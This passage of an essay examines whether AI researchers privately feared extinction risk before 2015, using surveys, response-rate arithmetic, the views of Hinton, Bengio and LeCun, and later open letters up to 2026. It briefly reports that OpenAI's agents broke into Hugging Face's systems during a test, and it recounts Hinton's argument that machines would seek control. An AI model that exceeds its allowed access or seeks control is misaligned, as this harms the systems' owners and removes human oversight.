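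The steady median is odd, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents may find 5% a comfortable answer when they consider an event unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. Another possible reason is that some later respondents had probably seen the earlier figure in the news and may have been reluctant to stray far from it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

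The median seems finally to have risen in the survey AI Impacts conducted in December 2024, which it published only in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, from 1,489 answers. The median was twice as high as a year earlier, while the mean hardly rose, as would happen if many moderately concerned people moved from about 5% to about 10%. But part of the change may be due to wording, because nearly all respondents answered this question in 2024, whereas in 2023 AI Impacts divided its respondents among three versions.

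Other recent studies show that experts who worry about AI often worry about risks other than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so even the top concern was far from a consensus. Because the question stopped at 2030, it also largely excluded fears about later developments, such as superintelligence in 2040.

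In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The 2009 AAAI panel was skeptical of an intelligence explosion, so opinion among leading researchers has apparently changed a great deal. But the sample was small, and the interviewees most often mentioned progress behind closed doors and the concentration of power.

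*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, by contrast, AI Impacts' respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Wanting a slowdown is a stronger position than wanting more safety research, because researchers could lose their own projects. Still, someone could favor a slowdown out of concern about unemployment or cyberattacks.

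### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A direct test of pluralistic ignorance would compare researchers' own worries with their guesses about their colleagues' worries. If many were privately worried and each thought the others were not, the guesses would be far too low. No survey from before 2015 appears to have collected both, so nobody can say whether worried researchers of that period misjudged their colleagues.

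The closest substitute is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports whether respondents agreed with about 30 statements and what percentage of their colleagues they guessed would agree. The main results come from the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who had done so.

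These researchers badly misjudged each other's views on some subjects. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Sixty-seven percent thought most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value, while the average guess for that share was 19 points too low. The respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors.

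In 2022, NLP researchers judged each other's views on artificial general intelligence fairly accurately. Fifty-eight percent of those surveyed agreed that understanding its potential development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and their guesses about each other's views were split in much the same way. Michael and colleagues concluded that the community knew the subject was controversial.

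This is good evidence against pluralistic ignorance in 2022, but weaker evidence about 2014. By 2022 researchers had seen several open letters and the earlier surveys, which may have corrected the kind of mistake the postdoc and the professor made in the Asilomar story. The statement covered benefits as well as risks, so researchers could agree with it without being worried.

Thirty-six percent agreed with another statement, much closer to extreme risk, that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often, which Michael and colleagues suggested might reflect the harm that technology already does to these groups. Because the catastrophe only had to be plausible, someone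 who put its chance at 1% could have agreed.

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, more than half of the respondents to one question thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, although forecasts varied widely. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that others think as we do the false consensus effect. It is nearly the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, and it should make a worried researcher feel less alone. But the question was about timing, where stating an opinion posed little risk to anyone's reputation, so people may have judged their colleagues' fears differently.

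### Who replied

Every survey since 2012 has missed most of the people it was meant to represent. In 2016, 39% of respondents placed Russell's problem in the top two categories of importance, but 79% of the researchers Grace and colleagues had contacted did not respond. Without an assumption about how they would have answered, the share of all contacted researchers who would have rated the problem that highly could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

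If nobody who stayed away agreed: 0.21 × 0.39 ≈ 8%.

If everybody who stayed away agreed: 0.08 + 0.79 = 87%.

Neither extreme is plausible. Suppose instead that people who considered the problem important were twice as likely to reply as the rest.

Share of all the researchers: 0.39 / (2 − 0.39) ≈ 24%.

The true bias may have been smaller, because the invitation did not mention the subject and the payment gave some people who found it silly a reason to finish. Grace and colleagues looked up 399 people who had not responded and compared them with 406 who had. The two groups came from similar regions, but the non-respondents had been in the field longer, 11.1 years on average instead of 8.6, and had more citations, about 4,500 each instead of 2,700. Grace and colleagues called these differences small. The differences matter a little more to the question of hidden concern, because senior researchers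 were the ones supposed to have been hiding it.

An event's topic can attract people whose views differ greatly from those of AI researchers in general. Before a public event at Harvard University about extinction risk from AI, audience members gave an average probability of 50.5% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in that survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection. Müller and Bostrom's two conference groups and many participants in Puerto Rico had probably selected themselves in the same way.

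The samples also changed between surveys. The most cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom were older than the average academic, while half of Grace and colleagues' respondents had careers of six years or less. The field grew very quickly after 2016, so many people who answered in 2023 had not been researchers in 2015 and could not have been hiding anything then. The response rate also fell, from 21% in 2016 to about 10% in 2024. Most groups of researchers that AI Impacts compared in 2023 had responded at similar rates, and Grace has complained that misunderstandings lead people to underestimate the method. But similar rates among men and women, or professors and students, cannot show whether worried and unworried people replied equally often.

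*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. Either way, researchers who had never studied the arguments were not hiding a fear of them.

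### How many researchers were concerned

The surveys suggest that, at most, a minority of researchers were worried before 2015. If researchers who saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome were twice as likely as others to answer Müller and Bostrom, then about a third of the 100 most cited authors saw such a chance. Fewer can have had extreme risk in mind, since those who replied gave existential catastrophe an average probability of only 8%. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of established researchers would have privately admitted to serious worry about existential catastrophe. That is many more than said so publicly, but the estimate is based on 29 replies to one questionnaire.

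Few researchers were strongly worried. In 2016, after the open letter had been publicized, only 5% of respondents considered Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and about 8% thought work on it was more valuable than work on other problems. These are the people one would expect to change their research or risk an argument with a colleague, and there were probably no more of them in 2014, before the letter.

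Concern was more common by the 2020s. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and by December 2024 the median respondent did. Most of this later concern was probably new. Researchers hiding their concern before the letter cannot easily explain a rise ten years later, when the subject had long been respectable.

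## Later open letters and what the 2015 signatories came to say, 2018 to 2026

Some of the most famous people who signed the 2015 letter have since explained their views at length, which makes it possible to trace how individual opinions developed, as anonymous surveys can't. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all signed it early, and they later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI might destroy humanity, while LeCun called the idea preposterous.

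### Hinton

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and gave a series of interviews. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). He explained the change at a conference that May. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had long thought computer models less powerful than the human brain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had changed his mind. He said they had far fewer connections than a brain but held about a thousand times as much knowledge as one person. Copies of a model could also share whatever any one of them learned, whereas it takes a long time to teach another person quantum mechanics.

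He thought such machines would be dangerous because he expected that somebody would eventually let them set their own subgoals, and that a machine would soon learn that more control helps it achieve almost any other goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had both made this argument before the 2015 letter.

Hinton had been pessimistic for years, too. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But the magazine also reported a conversation in which he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and worried that political systems would use it to terrorize people. He wasn't hiding his opinion, since the magazine printed it ten months after the letter. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when the danger would arrive. He therefore seems to have always thought very capable machines would be dangerous,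 but not to have worried much about them because they seemed so far away.

By May 2023, Hinton had been unable to sleep for months, he told The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), presumably because of AI. He probably had concerns during those months that he didn't voice, partly because he worked at Google. He wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about how it affected Google's business, and said "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that", according to *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*, a blog post that collects remarks from one of his interviews. This kind of silence has little to do with ridicule from colleagues, and a respectable open letter would not have ended it.

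Hinton's resignation is evidence that his worry was sincere, although he was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He was still worried in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

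### Bengio

Bengio's August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is the fullest account of how any signatory's opinion changed. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about machines with badly chosen goals, but he still felt good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He was glad that other people studied AI safety. A researcher with these opinions could have signed the 2015 letter without fearing human extinction.

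When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had been working on a way to give AI the ability to reason deliberately, which he thought it lacked, but GPT-4 made progress on reasoning, apparently with little more than extra computing power and training. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern "gradually grew during the winter and spring 2023", and he signed FLI's letter asking for a pause. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee that an AI agent would stay under control.

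Bengio's concern was new. His account of the change, written within months, is unflattering, since he called his earlier self wrong and short-sighted. It also agrees with what he told FLI in 2017, that he had not thought much about AI safety before the Asilomar meeting. In a second essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which suggests an older concern, but the past concerns he went on to list were discrimination and the concentration of power.

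Bengio thought that researchers want to see their work as good for humanity and so brush aside evidence that it may not be. He did not say that fear of his colleagues had kept him quiet. A researcher who brushes the evidence aside avoids forming a worry, so she has none to hide and an anonymous survey would not have found one. A conference that made the subject respectable would have helped only if it also made the danger feel close. Bengio attended such a conference and found its arguments impressive, but he did not become seriously worried until six years later.

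### LeCun

LeCun's opinion hardly changed. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away. He expected the machines to run in a data center with an off switch, and he thought people would not build a design they found unsafe. He proposed hard-wired limits on how machines pursue their objectives, and compared these limits to laws.

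In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He said that desire evolved in social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever without having it. This doesn't answer Hinton's argument that a machine would seek control as a means to some other goal. LeCun's better argument is that engineers made jet airliners safe through decades of testing and refinement. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died along the way. The comparison is reassuring only if people survive the early failures of AI and can learn from them, and Hinton doubts they would.

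LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta colored his opinion to some extent. He has since left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, and sounds at least as dismissive of AI risk. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). So Meta's influence can't fully explain his view, though he still has a financial interest in AI.

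That July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun blamed the people who had failed to isolate the agents properly, and said he worried more that large companies would shape regulation to keep out competitors. In 2016 he had argued that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes. By his own account, a leading laboratory had now made a serious one, although it was far from enough to cause a catastrophe.

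In January 2015, an observer who took the signatures of LeCun, Bengio and Hinton as evidence of a hidden fear of extinction would have been wrong about LeCun, about eight years early on Bengio, and partly right about Hinton, who saw a danger but thought it was more than half a century away. Three men are a tiny sample, but they are the signatories people most often cite to show that the field's leaders were worried in 2015. Bengio and Hinton, who did become worried, both attribute their worry mainly to language models that did not exist in 2015, and neither credits the letter or the San Juan meeting.

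### What the later texts asked for

Open letters published from 2023 onward contain stronger claims and demands than FLI's 2015 letter. The table compares the 2015 letter with four later texts.

| Text | What the signatories asked for | What they said about danger | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's open letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | There are "potential pitfalls" | 11,251 |
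| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | People might lose control of civilization, and AI might also spread propaganda and take jobs | More than 30,000 |
| Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI poses a risk of extinction, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds at its release |
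| FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, autumn 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody yet knows how to build it safely (implied) | 134,015 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to create tools for slowing AI development | AI may progress faster than people's ability to understand or control it | More than 1,100 at launch |

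The pause letter made the strongest immediate demand, but a signature on it is weaker evidence of a fear of extinction than a signature on the Statement on AI Risk. FLI gave so many reasons for the pause that a teacher worried about propaganda could sign. The Statement was a single sentence that named extinction and committed nobody to do anything. Someone who considered such fears unfounded had a clear reason to refuse, as LeCun did, but someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign.

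Signing the Statement on AI Risk required little of executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, but none of them is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, which would have stopped their companies' largest projects. Critics suspected that the executives signed for public relations, since a company benefits if people believe its products are extremely powerful. That suspicion applies much less to retired professors, and more than 100 professors of AI signed the statement.

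The Statement on Superintelligence collected 134,015 signatures, about 12 times as many as the 2015 letter. Hinton and Bengio were among the first to sign. The total is weak evidence of what AI researchers believe, however, because most of the signatories must be members of the public.

### Who signed only the mild text

Some prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, including Russell, Bengio and Bart Selman, signed both 2023 texts. Others are among the best-known signatories of only one. Hinton, Eric Horvitz, Peter Norvig, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever signed the Statement on AI Risk, while Moshe Vardi, Elon Musk, the software engineer Grady Booch and the former AAAI president Alan Mackworth signed the pause letter. LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Jen-Hsun Huang, who runs Nvidia, don't appear among the best-known signatories of either.

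These comparisons rely on selected lists of famous names, so they may miss less prominent signatories. The absence of a signature also doesn't show why someone didn't sign. Hinton, for example, was already worried when FLI published the pause letter, but he thought that stopping AI development might be rational and that expecting it was naive, given the competition between companies and between countries. Without LeCun's and Etzioni's public statements, it would be unclear whether they disagreed with the letter's fears, its remedy or its wording.

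The signatures of former skeptics are more revealing. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009, and Erik Brynjolfsson belonged to the Stanford panel that in 2016 doubted whether superhuman robots were possible. All three signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Selman also signed the pause letter. They may have become more worried, or they may have thought that even an unlikely extinction deserved attention. Horvitz had some reason to change his mind, because he was one of the Microsoft researchers who had just tested GPT-4 and published a paper claiming to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in it. Either way, their 2023 signatures are unlikely to reflect a fear they had hidden since 2009, because they had spent much of that time explaining publicly and in detail why they were not very afraid.

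The neuroscientist Christof Koch moved in the other direction. He attended the San Juan meeting and is not among the early signatories of the mild 2015 letter, but he signed the pause letter in 2023.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, both MIT students, wrote to the first 100 signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. Most of their contributors did not fear an apocalypse or expect a pause. FLI had collected hundreds of signatures weeks before publication by approaching people personally, so these early signatories were less exposed to the public excitement than those who signed afterwards, though they may have felt obliged to the person who asked them.

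Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but saw that the names of the main signatories would attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

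All of the contributors had serious concerns about AI and thought its development was too fast. They talked about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Vardi said that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with present dangers. The software researcher James Koppel opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too much. Benjamin Rosman, the Johannesburg professor, was somewhere in between. He worried about scams and the health of democracies, but also thought people might have only one chance to get AI right.

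The 37 contributors chose to reply, and the study could not include researchers who had refused to sign. It still rules out shallow endorsement as a general explanation, because most of the contributors had thought hard about AI's effects. Agreement with the text does not explain every signature either, since several contributors disagreed with much of it. They used a public letter to draw attention to problems that mattered to them, and accepted that readers would credit them with opinions they did not hold. The 2015 signatories may have done the same, but they had less need to, because their letter contained so little to disagree with.

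### Did the taboo end in 2017 or in 2023?

Six months after the pause letter, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that alarm about AI had since gone from taboo to mainstream. He thought people around the world had felt "a lot of pent-up anxiety" but had kept quiet for fear of looking like scaremongering Luddites. He gave the same account to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, and said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

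This does not fit well with the account that the 2015 and 2017 meetings had already broken the taboo. Tegmark had helped organize both, and a speaker at the second gave a popular talk about the taboo. If those meetings had fully broken it, there would have been little anxiety left for the pause letter to release.

The two claims are partly about different people, and they concern different opinions. A few hundred researchers and their acquaintances attended the earlier meetings, while Tegmark's examples in 2023 were politicians and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In 2015 researchers learned that they could respectably support safety research. Tegmark had deliberately steered that meeting away from arguments about how worried to be, and hardly anyone there proposed slowing down. A researcher could therefore have felt free to study AI safety in 2018 and still have hesitated to say that her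 colleagues should stop their work.

Some evidence supports Tegmark's account. The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, so public alarm grew much faster than private estimates did, as one would expect if people were starting to voice opinions they already had. At a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, according to Taylor. However, a researcher who privately puts the risk at 5% may not feel much anxiety, and nobody seems to have asked those executives the same question a year earlier.

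Tegmark also gave Albergotti a different explanation. He said that people had worried less before because they assumed they had decades to solve the problem, and that leading researchers had since cut their estimates to a year or two. If so, much of the worry was new. Tegmark had a motive to emphasize hidden anxiety, because the letter had not produced a pause and he was explaining why it had succeeded anyway. Hinton and Bengio, the best-documented cases, fit the explanation about shorter timelines much better than the one about hidden anxiety.

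Tegmark also said that many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but could not stop while their competitors continued. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, because a company could know what its rivals wanted and still lose customers by pausing alone. An open letter can correct a mistake about other people's opinions, but these companies would also need an agreement that each could trust the others to keep.

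### Employees ask for brakes

Employees of the leading AI companies addressed such an agreement in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement they published in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a real risk that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The AAAI panel had doubted something close to this in 2009. The employees asked only that governments have a way to slow development if necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

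Many of the employees who signed took less risk than people who criticize their industry in public usually do, because their bosses agreed with them. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the idea, and that Altman said the industry might have to pace its development. An Anthropic employee may have found it more awkward to refuse than to sign. The statement also suited the companies commercially, since each would rather slow down with its rivals than alone.

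Google did not immediately respond to Gold's questions, and Meta declined to comment. Signatures from their employees are therefore somewhat better evidence of concern, though senior people at both companies also signed, including Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that employees of Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed too. Nobody outside the campaign knows who signed first, or how many employees already knew that their managers approved.

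An early copy of the page lists 1,171 signatories, of whom 76 (about 6%) left comments. The comments again show how differently people can read the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted society to introduce it deliberately. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He signed to inform other people, which doesn't necessarily mean he was frightened.

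The statement is weak evidence of what researchers were hiding in 2015. None of the first 20 people listed on the page is among the prominent signatories of FLI's 2015 letter, and many of them were early in their careers then. But Amodei, Schulman and Chris Olah worked together on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, so they had been interested in the subject for at least a decade.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote that executives chose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private, according to International Business Times. Like Russell's 2015 remark about his senior colleagues, this is second-hand and names nobody, but Coxon was in a position to hear such things and gave up his job when he spoke. If he is right, some preference falsification continues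 inside the companies, but it concerns how worried the executives are, since the heads of both companies had already said publicly in May 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.
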